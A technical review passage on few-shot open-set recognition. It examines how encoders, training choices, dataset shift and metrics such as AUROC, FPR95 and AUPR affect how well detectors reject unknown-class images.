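where $s$ may now depend on the support set. The right-hand side doesn't contain the number of queries, unknown classes or episodes. Changing them makes the result more or less noisy, but doesn't shift it in either direction. One episode of Mehta and colleagues has only 100 pairs, for example, so its AUROC varies more than one from 5,625 pairs.

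Experiments support this. When Liu and colleagues varied the number of unknown classes from one to ten while keeping the total number of unknown queries fixed, AUROC changed only slightly. Jeong and colleagues also found their detector robust to this kind of variation.

The formula assumes that a query's score doesn't depend on the other queries, which is not true of every method. One detector from Kvinge and colleagues compares each query with the average embedding of the whole episode, including all the queries. The researchers chose to make half of those queries unknown. In a real collection with very few unknown images, the average would be different, which would change the scores.

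### The effect of the encoder and its training

The encoder makes comparisons between papers much harder. Researchers have tested PEELER on miniImageNet with three different encoders, always in 5-way episodes with five unknown classes:

| Tested by | Encoder | 1-shot accuracy | 1-shot AUROC | 5-shot accuracy | 5-shot AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition using Meta-Learning* | ResNet-18 | 58.3% | 61.7% | 75.1% | 69.9% |
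| *One-Class Meta-Learning* | ResNet-18 | 57.0% | 62.6% | 73.0% | 67.7% |
| *One-Class Meta-Learning* | Conv64, a small network | 51.4% | 56.8% | 66.9% | 60.8% |
| Jeong and colleagues | ResNet-12 | 65.9% | 60.6% | 80.6% | 67.4% |

Replacing ResNet-18 with the small network lowered the 5-shot AUROC by about seven points within the same paper. With ResNet-12, accuracy was much higher than in the original paper but AUROC was slightly lower, so an encoder that classifies better does not necessarily detect unknown classes better.

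Even the two ResNet-18 results differ by about two points in the 5-shot test, although *One-Class Meta-Learning* used the original code. The reported margins of error, 0.7 and 0.8 points, are too small to explain the gap. A new method that scores two points above a published result may therefore do so because of a difference in the training run.

The encoder can also change which method performs best. On CIFAR-100, Kvinge and colleagues compared their three detectors with two scores from Wang, Vicol and colleagues, one distance-based and one learned. With ResNet-18, the learned score came last of the five, at 84.7%. With a four-layer encoder it came first, at 75.9%, while the distance score fell from 88.6% to 67.2%. *One-Class Meta-Learning* reports a similar reversal on miniImageNet. A simple threshold had a higher AUROC than the paper's learned detector with ResNet-18 but a lower one with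 the small network, in both cases on top of the same few-shot classifier.

The ResNet-18 in Kvinge and colleagues' experiment also had the advantage of starting from weights trained on ImageNet, whose thousand classes may well include animals and objects like those in the test. Starting from these weights would invalidate a test on miniImageNet, because its images come from ImageNet.

Results also depend on which dataset the encoder trained on. Jeong and colleagues tested four detectors on CUB after training on tieredImageNet, and their 5-way 5-shot AUROCs were between 66% and 72%. Kvinge and colleagues trained their encoders on other CUB species and reported AUROCs between 88% and 91% with the same number of ways and shots. Both tests measure how well unknown birds are detected among known birds, but Jeong and colleagues applied the model to a new kind of image, while Kvinge and colleagues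 used models already trained on birds.

### Practising on unknown queries

Training can include out-of-episode queries too. In each training episode, PEELER draws ten of the 64 base classes and treats five as known and five as unknown. The network learns to label the known queries, and also to spread its probability evenly over the five known classes when a query is unknown. For an unknown query $\mathbf{x}$, PEELER adds this penalty to the training loss:

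$$L_o(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} p(y=n \mid \mathbf{x}) \log p(y=n \mid \mathbf{x}).$$

This is the entropy with a minus sign, so minimising it discourages confident answers on unknown queries.

Mehta and colleagues do something similar but also blend out-of-episode images with images of known classes. For example, the label for a blend of 70% Newfoundland and 30% Labrador assigns 70% of the probability to Newfoundland and spreads the other 30% evenly over all known classes.

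Jeong and colleagues object that detection depends heavily on which classes are treated as unknown in training. They found a large difference in detection between training with unknown classes close to the known ones and training with distant ones. The unknown inputs in a real application may not resemble either kind.

The objection also applies to the test itself. Its unknown queries come from the same dataset as those used in training, so it favours methods trained on unknown queries. Comparing such a method with one trained only on known queries therefore measures the benefit of that training as well as the quality of the confidence score. Mehta and colleagues partly avoid this problem by also giving out-of-episode images to two of the rival methods.

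### Five known classes or ten

The number of known classes also affects AUROC, but the evidence conflicts on whether more classes raise or lower it. Liu and colleagues found that detection was better with ten known classes than with five. In the 1-shot test, the AUROC of the full PEELER method rose from 61.7% to 75.0%, while its accuracy fell from 58.3% to 41.9%. AUROC rose by between 11 and 13 points for all four variants they tested.

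The drop in accuracy is expected because there are more classes to confuse, but the rise in AUROC is surprisingly large. A plain prototypical network had an AUROC of 71.3% with ten known classes and one example of each, but only 66.0% with five known classes and five examples of each. So doubling the number of classes helped more than having five times as many examples per class. Liu and colleagues conclude that tasks with more varied known classes are more robust to unknown queries.

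A simple calculation suggests that a detector becomes more likely to accept an unknown query as the number of known classes, $N$, grows. Suppose the detector checks each known class separately and accepts a query that matches any of them. If an unknown query has a 10% chance of matching each class by mistake, independently of the others, the detector accepts it with probability $1 - 0.9^N$. This probability is 10% with one known class, 41% with five and 65% with ten.

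The results in *One-Class Meta-Learning* fit this calculation. *One-Class Meta-Learning* tested its two detectors, which check each class separately, with one known class and with five. Using the small encoder and one example per class, both had an AUROC of about 0.76 with one known class and 0.60 to 0.63 with five. With five examples per class, the AUROC fell from about 0.85 to between 0.65 and 0.68. The comparison is imperfect because the two tests used different underlying few-shot classifiers.

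The kind of score may explain the disagreement. A softmax probability is relative, so an unknown query gets a high one only if it is much closer to one prototype than to all the others. With ten known classes instead of five, another prototype is more likely to be close enough to lower the top probability. The same can happen to a known query, but its own prototype should usually be closer. According to *One-Class Meta-Learning*, PEELER uses softmax scores. However, Liu and colleagues describe rejecting queries by distance to the nearest prototype as well as by top probability, so this explanation is uncertain.

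Training is another possible cause. Liu and colleagues say that when they compared five and ten known classes, they kept the unknown part of both training and testing fixed, which suggests that they changed the number of known classes in training too. Snell and colleagues found earlier that training on more classes at once can produce a better encoder. Testing a single trained encoder on both 5-way and 10-way episodes would separate the two effects. None of the other four papers in the first table includes a 10-way test, so for now it is safest to compare AUROCs only between tests with the same number of known classes.

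## What else can count as out of distribution in a few-shot task?

A Labrador is one kind of unfamiliar input for a classifier whose support set contains only Newfoundlands and pugs. The same classifier might also receive a handwritten digit or a Newfoundland photographed in fog, and its next support set might contain no dogs at all. Researchers call all of these cases out-of-distribution (OOD), but the classifier should not always reject them.

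| What is unusual | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| The query's class is unknown, but it comes from the same dataset | A Labrador, when the known classes are Newfoundlands and pugs | Reject it |
| The query comes from another dataset | A handwritten digit among dog photographs | Reject it, unless it shows a known class |
| The class is known, but the style has changed | A Newfoundland in fog | Label it "Newfoundland" |
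| The whole episode, support set included, comes from a dataset unlike the training data | Satellite images, for an encoder trained on everyday photographs | Label queries of known classes and reject the others |

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) distinguishes covariate shift, where the inputs look different but their relation to the labels stays the same, from semantic shift, where new classes appear. Fog is a covariate shift, the Labrador is a semantic shift, and the digit is both.

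### Queries from another dataset

When a new dataset changes both the class and the style, a detector can do well by detecting either change. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, criticise ordinary OOD benchmarks for combining the two. For example, a classifier trained on ImageNet may have to reject images from Places, a scene dataset that differs from ImageNet in both class and style.

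A query from another dataset may also show a known class. According to *CrossTransformers* (2020), COCO has many classes similar to ImageNet's, but its objects are usually not the main subject of the photograph and may be blurry or partly hidden. If Newfoundland is one of the task's classes, a partly hidden Newfoundland from COCO should still get that label.

Whether unknown queries from a second dataset are easier to reject can depend on where the known classes come from. The detector of Jeong and colleagues, trained on tieredImageNet, rejected birds from CUB more easily than unknown classes from tieredImageNet, but only when the known classes also came from tieredImageNet. The table also gives results with birds as the known classes, again as 5-way 5-shot AUROCs for one version of the detector.

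| | Unknown classes from tieredImageNet | Unknown classes from CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Known classes from tieredImageNet | 82.0% | 90.1% |
| Known classes from CUB | 69.6% | 71.1% |

Taking the unknown queries from the other dataset lowered the AUROC slightly when the known classes were birds. This is surprising, because a bus looks much less like a sparrow than another bird does.

The result may not be reliable. *Unlocking Transfer Learning for Open-World Few-Shot Recognition* (2024) reports an AUROC of 99.5% for the same detector with known birds and unknown tieredImageNet classes. Jeong and colleagues' paper reports only 69.4% for one version of the detector in this test, although that version's figures match the 2024 paper's in the other two tests with birds. The 99.5% fits the intuition about buses and sparrows, but it could also come from a difference in how the two groups prepared the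 images. Until someone explains the gap, neither number is good evidence of how hard it is to reject queries from another dataset.

### A known class in a new style

A detector that rejects everything unusual will also reject known classes in a new style. In the toy example from the first section, the prototypes for Newfoundlands and pugs were at (0, 0) and (3, 0), and a distance threshold of −2 correctly rejected the Labrador. Suppose a Newfoundland in fog is embedded at (0, 3). Its squared distances to the prototypes are 9 and 18, so the classifier labels it correctly, but the detector rejects it because its distance score of −9 is far below the threshold. A detector that used the maximum softmax probability (MSP) would accept the foggy Newfoundland, whose MSP is about 0.9999, but it would also wrongly accept the Labrador.

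Bennequin, Bouvier and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Few-Shot Learning and Adaptation*, built a test for this problem, which they call support-query shift. For example, the support photographs might be grainy while the queries have altered contrast. Every query belongs to a class in the support set, but the network saw neither the classes nor the distortions during training. In a version with handwritten characters, one person writes the support set and another writes the queries.

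The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary prototypical network and of Bennequin and colleagues' method. The last column shows their method's accuracy when the support set and the queries come from the same distribution.

| Test | Prototypical network, with shift | Their method, with shift | Their method, no shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 with distortions, 5-shot | 42.8% | 49.7% | 88.5% |
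| miniImageNet with distortions, 5-shot | 47.6% | 59.9% | 75.2% |
| Handwritten characters, 1-shot | 84.3% | 93.6% | 99.7% |

The low scores reflect a mismatch between the support set and the queries as well as the distortion itself. On CIFAR-100, their method lost almost 39 points when the two had different distortions. A query's distance to a prototype is only useful if the two are comparable, and here a difference in distortion can move a photograph further in the embedding space than a change of class does.

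They try to undo the shift before classifying the queries. They use optimal transport, which matches two sets of points with the least total movement, to pair the support embeddings with the query embeddings. They then move each support embedding to a weighted average of the query embeddings matched with it, and compute the prototypes from the moved points.

This would probably work badly if some of the queries were Labradors. Optimal transport in this form has to match every query with something in the support set, so it would move some support photographs of Newfoundlands or pugs towards the Labradors. The method can treat any difference between the support set and the queries as a change of style because the test contains no unknown classes. The out-of-episode test does include unknown classes, but its known and unknown queries normally come from the same dataset, with no deliberate difference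 in style. A model could do well on both tests and still fail on a mixture of foggy photographs of Newfoundlands and clear photographs of Labradors.

Wang, Vaze and Han discuss the same conflict for ordinary classifiers, between classifying correctly despite a covariate shift and detecting the shift. They propose a metric, "Outlier-Aware Accuracy", that accounts for both goals.

### Is out-of-support detection a separate problem?

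Kvinge and colleagues argue that finding the Labrador is a different problem from OOD detection. They call a query "out-of-support" if, like the Labrador, it comes from the same data distribution as the labelled examples but belongs to none of their classes. They reserve "OOD" for inputs from a different distribution, such as the handwritten digit.

They first argue that known and unknown breeds differ only in "subtle and arbitrary ways", whereas standard OOD tests use visually distinct images. This is true of many tests, but the difference seems to be one of degree. Mehta and colleagues treat their "near" outliers as a harder case of OOD detection than "far" ones from other datasets. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) graded subsets of ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, by how much they differed from the known data in class (semantic shift) and in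 style. For most detectors, AUROC was nearly 40% higher at the largest semantic shift than at the smallest. The results suggest no obvious line between two problems.

Research on ordinary classifiers also suggests that near and far inputs have much in common. Open-set recognition tests usually hold out classes from the same dataset, as the out-of-episode test does, while OOD tests use other datasets. Wang, Vaze and Han ran methods from both fields on both kinds of test and found that methods that did well on one tended to do well on the other. With ordinary training, MSP averaged an AUROC of 93.4% on the OOD tests and 88.9% on the open-set tests. The largest class score before the softmax, a measure developed for open-set recognition, did better on both, at 94.4% and 90.3%.

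These classifiers had plenty of training data, however, and Kvinge and colleagues point out that few-shot models do not. The Mahalanobis distance detector improves greatly on MSP when data is plentiful, but in Mehta and colleagues' 5-shot test on CIFAR-FS, its AUROC was almost 15 points lower than MSP's. So a method's success in ordinary OOD detection is weak evidence that it will work with five images per class.

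Kvinge and colleagues also point out that a dataset defines what is OOD, while a small support set defines what is out-of-support, so the answer can change from one episode to the next. This is a real difference from the usual benchmarks, but it doesn't put the problem outside OOD detection. Let $C$ be the set of known classes in an episode, with $N$ members. If the known queries are spread evenly over these classes, their distribution is

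$$p_C(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c \in C} p(\mathbf{x} \mid y = c).$$

Photographs of Labradors do not come from $p_C$ when $C$ contains only Newfoundlands and pugs. They share a distribution with the known queries only if "the distribution" means the whole collection of dog photographs. Out-of-support detection can therefore count as OOD detection in which $p_C$ changes with every episode. Kvinge and colleagues accept that photographs of the known and unknown breeds have different distributions.

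Their last argument is that few-shot models may work entirely outside their training distribution. If an encoder trained on photographs receives an episode of handwritten characters, every query is unlike its training data, whether or not the query's class is known. This makes detection harder, but the same would be true of ordinary OOD detection if the known classes were unlike the encoder's training data.

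To support the whole argument, Kvinge and colleagues cite Wang, Vicol and colleagues, who found that a few-shot version of MSP struggled. In tests by Mehta and colleagues, however, MSP beat several newer detectors. There is still a good case for methods designed for few-shot tasks, but it rests more on the small support set and the changing classes than on the similarity between classes such as Labradors and Newfoundlands.

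The definition also excludes some queries that the user needs the model to reject. For example, a handwritten digit in the dog collection is not out-of-support, because it does not come from the same distribution as the dogs. Kvinge and colleagues' experiments do not include such queries.

### Whole episodes from unfamiliar datasets

Few-shot classifiers are most useful where nobody has a large labelled dataset to train on, so it matters how well they work on unfamiliar datasets. *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2026) describes a current classification test of this kind, which trains a model on miniImageNet and draws 5-way episodes from CUB, EuroSAT (ten classes of satellite image) and ISIC 2019 (eight classes of skin image). Unknown queries could be added to these tests, but the choice of unknown classes would be limited. With five known classes,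 ISIC has only three left.

Kvinge and colleagues included unknown queries. They trained on a few-shot split of ImageNet, then ran 5-way 5-shot episodes on held-out ImageNet classes and on five other datasets: CIFAR-100, Omniglot's handwritten characters, Aircraft, Describable Textures and Fruits 360.

They compared five detectors, including the distance score and the learned score of Wang, Vicol and colleagues. The other three add an option for unknown queries to the softmax, and differ in how they set that option's distance from the query. Background detection uses a fixed distance, GROOS uses the distance to a fixed point, and Centered GROOS uses the distance to the average embedding of the episode. The table gives the AUROC of each detector with a ResNet-18 encoder.

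| Detector | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Omniglot | Aircraft | Textures | Fruits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 95.0% | 80.1% | 85.5% | 59.4% | 72.7% | 95.3% |
| Learned score | 92.6% | 76.3% | 68.5% | 54.7% | 65.3% | 89.0% |
| Background | 93.6% | 77.5% | 58.6% | 58.4% | 71.8% | 89.8% |
| GROOS | 95.7% | 74.3% | 74.6% | 53.8% | 75.2% | 91.2% |
| Centered GROOS | 95.0% | 80.6% | 82.1% | 61.8% | 82.3% | 96.2% |

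Every detector did worse when Kvinge and colleagues trained on ImageNet instead of on other classes of the test dataset. AUROCs were 8 to 16 points lower on CIFAR-100 and 14 to 40 points lower on Omniglot. GROOS was best or joint best on both datasets after training on their other classes, but it came last on CIFAR-100 after training on ImageNet. Its fixed point helps only if the encoder has learned to arrange the classes around it.

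Centered GROOS had the highest AUROC on four of the five new datasets, but only its lead on Textures was large. On CIFAR-100 it beat the plain distance score by half a point, which is within the reported margin of error. Its lead on Aircraft was 2.4 points, with a reported margin of 4.7. That margin may be a misprint, because the matching margin for the area under the precision-recall curve is only 0.4.

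The exception was Omniglot, where the distance score reached 85.5%, more than three points above Centered GROOS. Kvinge and colleagues consider Omniglot the dataset least like ImageNet. They conjecture that Centered GROOS suits mildly unfamiliar data, while the simpler distance score may be better for very unfamiliar data. The distance score also won on Omniglot with a larger encoder and, by only 0.4 points, with a smaller one. But one dataset is too few to support a rule about very unfamiliar data.

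The results also show that "unlike the training data" is too vague to predict how hard a dataset will be. Kvinge and colleagues call Aircraft mildly unfamiliar, yet every detector did worse on it than on Omniglot, except for background detection, which did about equally badly on both. *CrossTransformers* suggests an explanation. Omniglot has new classes in a very different kind of image, whereas the Aircraft photographs look ordinary but correspond to only one class in the ImageNet training data used there. Training an encoder to recognise aircraft as a single class does little to teach it the differences between aircraft models, but only those differences separate the known classes from the unknown ones in an Aircraft episode.

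With a small four-layer encoder, the distance score's AUROC fell from 95.0% to 71.3% on ImageNet but stayed at 96.0% on Fruits. The fruit pictures must differ in ways that even a weak encoder can detect, so a high score on them is little evidence that a detector can handle unfamiliar data.

The ImageNet results also need caution because the ResNet-18's starting weights were probably trained on the supposedly held-out classes, which may explain part of the gap between the two encoders. *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* gives the same warning about its own pre-trained encoder and the miniImageNet test classes.

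### Standard benchmarks are out of distribution too

Kvinge and colleagues call the held-out ImageNet classes "in-distribution", a common usage when the training and test classes come from one dataset. Setlur, Li and Smith (2021), in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, argue that this usage is wrong even for miniImageNet. A few-shot learner trains on many tasks, so they ask whether the test tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. In miniImageNet, the two sets of tasks share no classes.

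Splitting the classes at random does not solve this. In ordinary machine learning, randomly splitting images gives training and test images from the same distribution. The few-shot equivalent would be to split the tasks at random, but then Newfoundlands would appear in both training and test tasks.

Setlur and colleagues show that tasks drawn from a single distribution would almost never produce a split like miniImageNet's. Suppose each task uses $n$ classes, drawn evenly from a pool of $L$, and training consists of $N$ tasks. The expected number of different classes in training is

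$$L\left(1-\left(1-\frac{n}{L}\right)^{N}\right).$$

If 1,000 training tasks each draw five classes at random from miniImageNet's 100, the chance that training misses any given class is $0.95^{1000}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-23}$, so there would be no new classes left for testing. With a pool of 10,000 classes, many would remain unseen, but training would cover about 3,900 classes instead of miniImageNet's 64. Neither pool gives both a small set of training classes and a separate set of test classes.

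"In-distribution" therefore has at least three meanings in this literature. Mehta and colleagues use it for queries whose class is in the support set, Kvinge and colleagues for a test dataset that matches the training dataset, and Setlur and colleagues for test tasks that come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Suppose a Labrador from the miniImageNet test classes appears as an unknown query. The query is OOD in the first sense, its dataset is in-distribution in the second, and its task is OOD in the third. If the support set included Labradors, only the first classification would change. "In-distribution accuracy" on miniImageNet is usually accuracy on classes that the encoder has never trained on.

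The distinction affects which method looks best. Setlur and colleagues compared a prototypical network with a method that fits a support vector machine classifier to the support embeddings. On the usual miniImageNet test, the support vector machine was more accurate (77.7% against 76.2%). They also built a test from photographs of shoes, where each task is to recognise a pair of attributes and the training and test tasks come from the same distribution. On this test, after training on 50 tasks, the prototypical network was more accurate (77.7% against 74.1%).

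Shoes and everyday objects differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone would prove little. But Setlur and colleagues also tested on new photographs of the miniImageNet base classes, and the methods ranked in the same order as on the shoes. Rejection could be tested in a similar way, by drawing both the known and the unknown classes from the base classes and using new photographs. This would show how much of a detector's difficulty comes from classes that are new to its encoder.

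With only 20 test classes, the ranking of two models can also depend on which classes were chosen. Setlur and colleagues took two trained models whose accuracies differed by 0.5 points over a pool of 120 unused ImageNet classes, then repeatedly drew 20 of those classes at random as the test set. The worse model scored higher in 15% of the draws. In a similar experiment with a pool of 552 classes and models trained on tieredImageNet, the order was wrong in 9% of draws with 20 test classes and in none with 160. They measured only accuracy, but an out-of-episode test on miniImageNet draws both its known and its unknown classes from the same 20, so small differences in AUROC are probably no more reliable than small differences in accuracy. Running more episodes makes the average for those 20 classes more precise, but it can't show whether the result would hold for other classes.

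## What do the metrics measure, and what do they hide?

AUROC compares the scores of known and unknown queries without using a threshold. Someone sorting a collection of dog photographs needs a threshold, because each photograph either gets a breed label or goes on the "neither" pile. Researchers therefore also report metrics that count errors at a particular threshold, or that combine rejection with classification. These metrics can rank detectors differently from AUROC. Several also depend on details of the test that don't affect AUROC on average.

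### Known or unknown as the positive class

Most of these metrics treat detection as a yes-or-no question, so researchers have to decide which answer is "positive". *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) treats in-distribution inputs as positive, while *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) treats out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs as positive. With known queries as the positive class, the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR) are

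$$\text{TPR} = \frac{\text{known queries accepted}}{\text{all known queries}}, \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{\text{unknown queries accepted}}{\text{all unknown queries}}.$$

With unknown queries as the positive class, the TPR is the share of unknown queries rejected and the FPR is the share of known queries rejected.

AUROC is the same whether known or unknown queries are the positive class, as long as the score's sign is flipped too, because it is computed from the same pairs of known and unknown queries. FPR95, the FPR at the threshold where the TPR is 95%, can change greatly. Suppose an episode has 20 known and 20 unknown queries. Two unknown queries score higher than every known query and the other 18 score lower, so the AUROC is 0.9. If known queries are positive, a threshold that accepts 19 of them also accepts the two high-scoring unknown queries, and the FPR95 is 10%. If unknown queries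 are positive, the detector has to reject 19 of them. At least one of those 19 scores higher than every known query, so the detector also rejects all 20 known queries, and the FPR95 is 100%.

Known queries are the usual choice for this metric. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a paper on arc welding, describes FPR95 as the share of OOD samples that a model accepts when it correctly identifies 95% of in-distribution ones. In symbols, if $s$ is the confidence score, $U$ is the set of unknown queries and $\tau_{95}$ is the highest threshold that accepts at least 95% of the known queries,

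$$\text{FPR95} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in U}\mathbb{1}[s(\mathbf{x}) \ge \tau_{95}],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. FPR90 is the same with 90% in place of 95%.

A detector can have a respectable AUROC and a very poor FPR95. *Glocal Energy-based Learning for Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Pang et al., 2023) reports both metrics for a detector that compares images as a whole and region by region. In 5-way 5-shot episodes on miniImageNet, its AUROC was 82.3% and its FPR95 was 61.5%. The paper's definition of FPR95 doesn't state which class is positive. On the usual reading, where known images are positive, a user who wanted to keep 95% of the known images would also accept more than 60% of the unknown ones. With one example per class, the AUROC was 73.7% and the FPR95 was 74.1%.

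### FPR95 in small episodes

When researchers compute FPR95 separately for each episode, the result can depend on one or two photographs. Kvinge and colleagues used 40 known queries per episode. The threshold must accept 95% of them, or 38, so it can reject only two and equals the third-lowest known score.

Suppose the three lowest scores among the known queries are 0.1, 0.15 and 0.5, so the threshold is 0.5. If the third query had scored 0.2, the threshold would fall to 0.2, and the detector would accept every unknown query scoring between 0.2 and 0.5. If all the unknown queries scored in that range, FPR95 would rise from 0% to 100%. But the AUROC could change by at most 2.5 points, because each known query appears in one fortieth of the known-unknown pairs.

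Averaging over many episodes removes most of this noise, but it doesn't remove FPR95's dependence on the number of known queries. The threshold is set using the same few known queries on which the 95% acceptance rate is measured. If the threshold is the $k$-th lowest of $n$ known scores, a new query from the same known classes falls below it with probability $k/(n+1)$, assuming no ties. The table applies this formula to three episode sizes.

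| Known queries | Number to accept for 95% | Share of new known queries accepted, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90.9% |
| 40 | 38 | 92.7% |
| 75 | 72 | 94.7% |

In an episode with ten known queries, the detector must accept all ten to reach the 95% that FPR95 requires, so the lowest score among them sets the threshold. FPR90 allows it to reject one. This may be one reason why Mehta and colleagues, whose episodes have ten known queries, report FPR90. But FPR90 and FPR95 are not comparable, and FPR95 values from episodes of different sizes are not strictly comparable either.

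### The share of unknown queries

None of the metrics so far depends on how common unknown queries are, since each rate describes only the known or only the unknown group. A user who looks through the rejected photographs sees both groups mixed together. Precision describes that mixture. With unknown queries as the positive class,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{unknown queries rejected}}{\text{all queries rejected}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{unknown queries rejected}}{\text{all unknown queries}}.$$

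Take a detector that rejects 80% of unknown queries and 10% of known ones. Among 1,000 photographs of which half are unknown, it rejects 400 unknown and 50 known photographs, so its precision is 0.89. If only a tenth are unknown, it rejects 80 unknown and 90 known photographs, and its precision is 0.47. The detector is the same, but more than half of its "neither" pile now consists of Newfoundlands and pugs. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the queries are unknown and the detector rejects a share $r$ of the unknown and $f$ of the known ones,

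$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) summarises precision over all thresholds. A common way to compute it is to go through the thresholds from the strictest to the loosest and add up

$$\text{AUPR} = \sum_i (R_i - R_{i-1})\,P_i,$$

where $P_i$ and $R_i$ are the precision and recall at the $i$-th threshold and $R_0 = 0$. Random scores give an AUPR of about the share of positives, so chance level is 0.5 in a balanced test and 0.1 when a tenth of the queries are positive.

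The four dogs from the first section show how much this matters. The Newfoundland scored 0.9, the Labrador 0.7, the pug 0.6 and the Tibetan terrier 0.4, which gives an AUROC of 0.75 and an AUPR of 0.83 whichever class is positive. If there were instead nine Labradors with a score of 0.7 and nine terriers with a score of 0.4, the AUROC would still be 0.75, but the AUPR would fall to 0.59 with known breeds as positive and rise to 0.97 with unknown breeds as positive. An AUPR is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which class is positive and what share of the queries it makes up.

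Wang, Pang and colleagues recommend AUPR for highly unbalanced datasets, but half of their own queries are unknown. They report AUROC and AUPR for four versions of their detector on three datasets, with one and with five examples per class. The two numbers differ by less than 1.2 points in all 24 cases, so AUPR added very little. AUPR would be more useful in a test with a realistic share of unknown queries, although that share varies by application, from 29% in the chatbot test of Tan and colleagues to about 80% in the pilot study of Zhan and colleagues.

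### Combining rejection with classification

Few-shot papers usually give closed-set accuracy next to AUROC. If $K$ is the set of known queries, $y$ the true class and $\hat{y}$ the predicted one,

$$\text{ACC} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in K}\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}(\mathbf{x}) = y(\mathbf{x})].$$

Two models can have the same accuracy and the same AUROC but differ in how many of their remaining labels are right after they reject some queries. Suppose each labels eight of ten known photographs correctly, and a threshold then rejects two of the ten. If one model rejects the two it mislabelled, all eight remaining labels are right. If the other rejects two it labelled correctly, only six of the eight are right. Accuracy misses this difference because it is computed before any rejection, and AUROC misses it because it treats all known queries alike, whether or not the model labelled them correctly.

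*One-Class Meta-Learning* adds two metrics from ordinary open-set recognition for this reason. Normalised accuracy averages the accuracy on known samples (AKS), which is the share of known queries that the model both accepts and labels correctly, and the accuracy on unknown samples (AUS), which is the share of unknown queries that it rejects:

$$\text{NA} = \lambda\,\text{AKS} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUS}, \qquad \lambda = 0.5.$$

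An older formula for AKS treated each known class as a separate yes-or-no decision and measured the share of correct decisions. If Newfoundland is one of five known classes, a model that rejects a Newfoundland as unknown is still right about the other four, so it scores 80% on an image it got wrong. *One-Class Meta-Learning* instead uses the share of correct labels.

The other metric, F1-open, treats each known class as positive in turn. For class $i$, let $TP_i$ be the number of its queries labelled correctly, $FP_i$ the number of other queries given its label, and $FN_i$ the number of its queries that the model missed. Then

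$$P = \frac{\sum_i TP_i}{\sum_i (TP_i+FP_i)}, \qquad R = \frac{\sum_i TP_i}{\sum_i (TP_i+FN_i)}, \qquad \text{F1-open} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The sums cover only the known classes. Accepting a Labrador lowers $P$, but rejecting one adds nothing to the sums, so a model that rejects everything has an F1-open of zero.

By the formula above, the same model should have a normalised accuracy of 50%, since it gets every unknown query right and every known one wrong. But in the paper's 1-shot test on birds, a prototypical network with a threshold has an F1-open of 0.001 and a normalised accuracy of only 25%. Taken literally, the two figures mean it accepted about half of the unknown birds but labelled almost no known bird correctly. This is hard to believe for a model with a closed-set accuracy of 42% and an AUROC of 0.57. The paper doesn't explain the figures, so its normalised accuracies should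 be treated with some caution.

Wang, Pang and colleagues report another F1, for detection alone. It requires a decision about every query, so they label the 75 queries with the highest "unknown" scores in each episode as unknown. Exactly 75 of the 150 queries are unknown, so every known query wrongly included leaves out one unknown query, which makes precision, recall and F1 equal. Their 1-shot F1 of 67.7% on miniImageNet means that about 51 of the 75 chosen queries were unknown, compared with 37 or 38 from random guessing.

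A user couldn't make decisions this way without knowing how many photographs are unknown. With 75 known photographs and 15 unknown ones, rejecting the top 75 would reject at least 60 known photographs, however good the score was.

### One threshold for many episodes

Researchers usually compute an AUROC for each episode and average the results. This measures how well a detector ranks queries within an episode, but it can hide the fact that each episode needs a different threshold. Take two episodes with these scores:

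| Episode | Known queries | Unknown queries | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.6 | 1 |
| B | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.2 | 1 |

The average AUROC is 1, but no single threshold works for both episodes. A threshold of 0.75 is perfect for episode A but rejects everything in episode B, while a threshold of 0.35 is perfect for B but accepts everything in A.

Pooling the queries from both episodes gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, each with one known and one unknown query. The two known queries from A are ranked correctly against all four unknown queries, which gives eight correct pairs. The two from B are ranked correctly only against the unknown queries from B, which gives four more. The pooled AUROC is 12/16, or 0.75, even though the AUROC within each episode is 1.

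With many episodes, pooling measures almost nothing but this kind of transfer. Suppose there are $T$ episodes with the same numbers of known and unknown queries. Let $W$ be the average AUROC within episodes and $C$ the average over pairs whose two queries come from different episodes. Then

$$\text{pooled AUROC} = \frac{1}{T}\,W + \left(1-\frac{1}{T}\right)C.$$

With 600 episodes, only one in 600 of the pairs compared in the pooled AUROC comes from a single episode. The average and pooled AUROC therefore measure different things, and reporting both would be useful. The average is enough if the user can set a new threshold for every support set. But a support set has only a few photographs of each known class and none of the unknown ones, which leaves little data for setting a threshold.

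Even a plot of pooled scores can hide differences between episodes. Wang, Pang and colleagues show histograms of known and unknown scores from 600 episodes, but within each episode they first shift the scores if any are negative, then divide them by the highest one. A real system that receives one photograph at a time can't rescale its scores this way.

*One-Class Meta-Learning* has clear examples of methods that rank queries well but have useless thresholds. One test on miniImageNet had one known class with one example, and half of the queries were unknown. Support vector data description, an older method that draws a boundary around the known examples, had an AUROC of 0.70. But the boundary had shrunk around the single example, so the method rejected every query, and its accuracy at telling known from unknown was 50.0%, with an F1 of zero.

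The paper's own two detectors had nearly the same AUROC in this test, 0.764 and 0.759. But at the thresholds they learned in training, the first made the right decision for 57.6% of queries and the second for 68.1%. The AUROCs alone don't show this difference.

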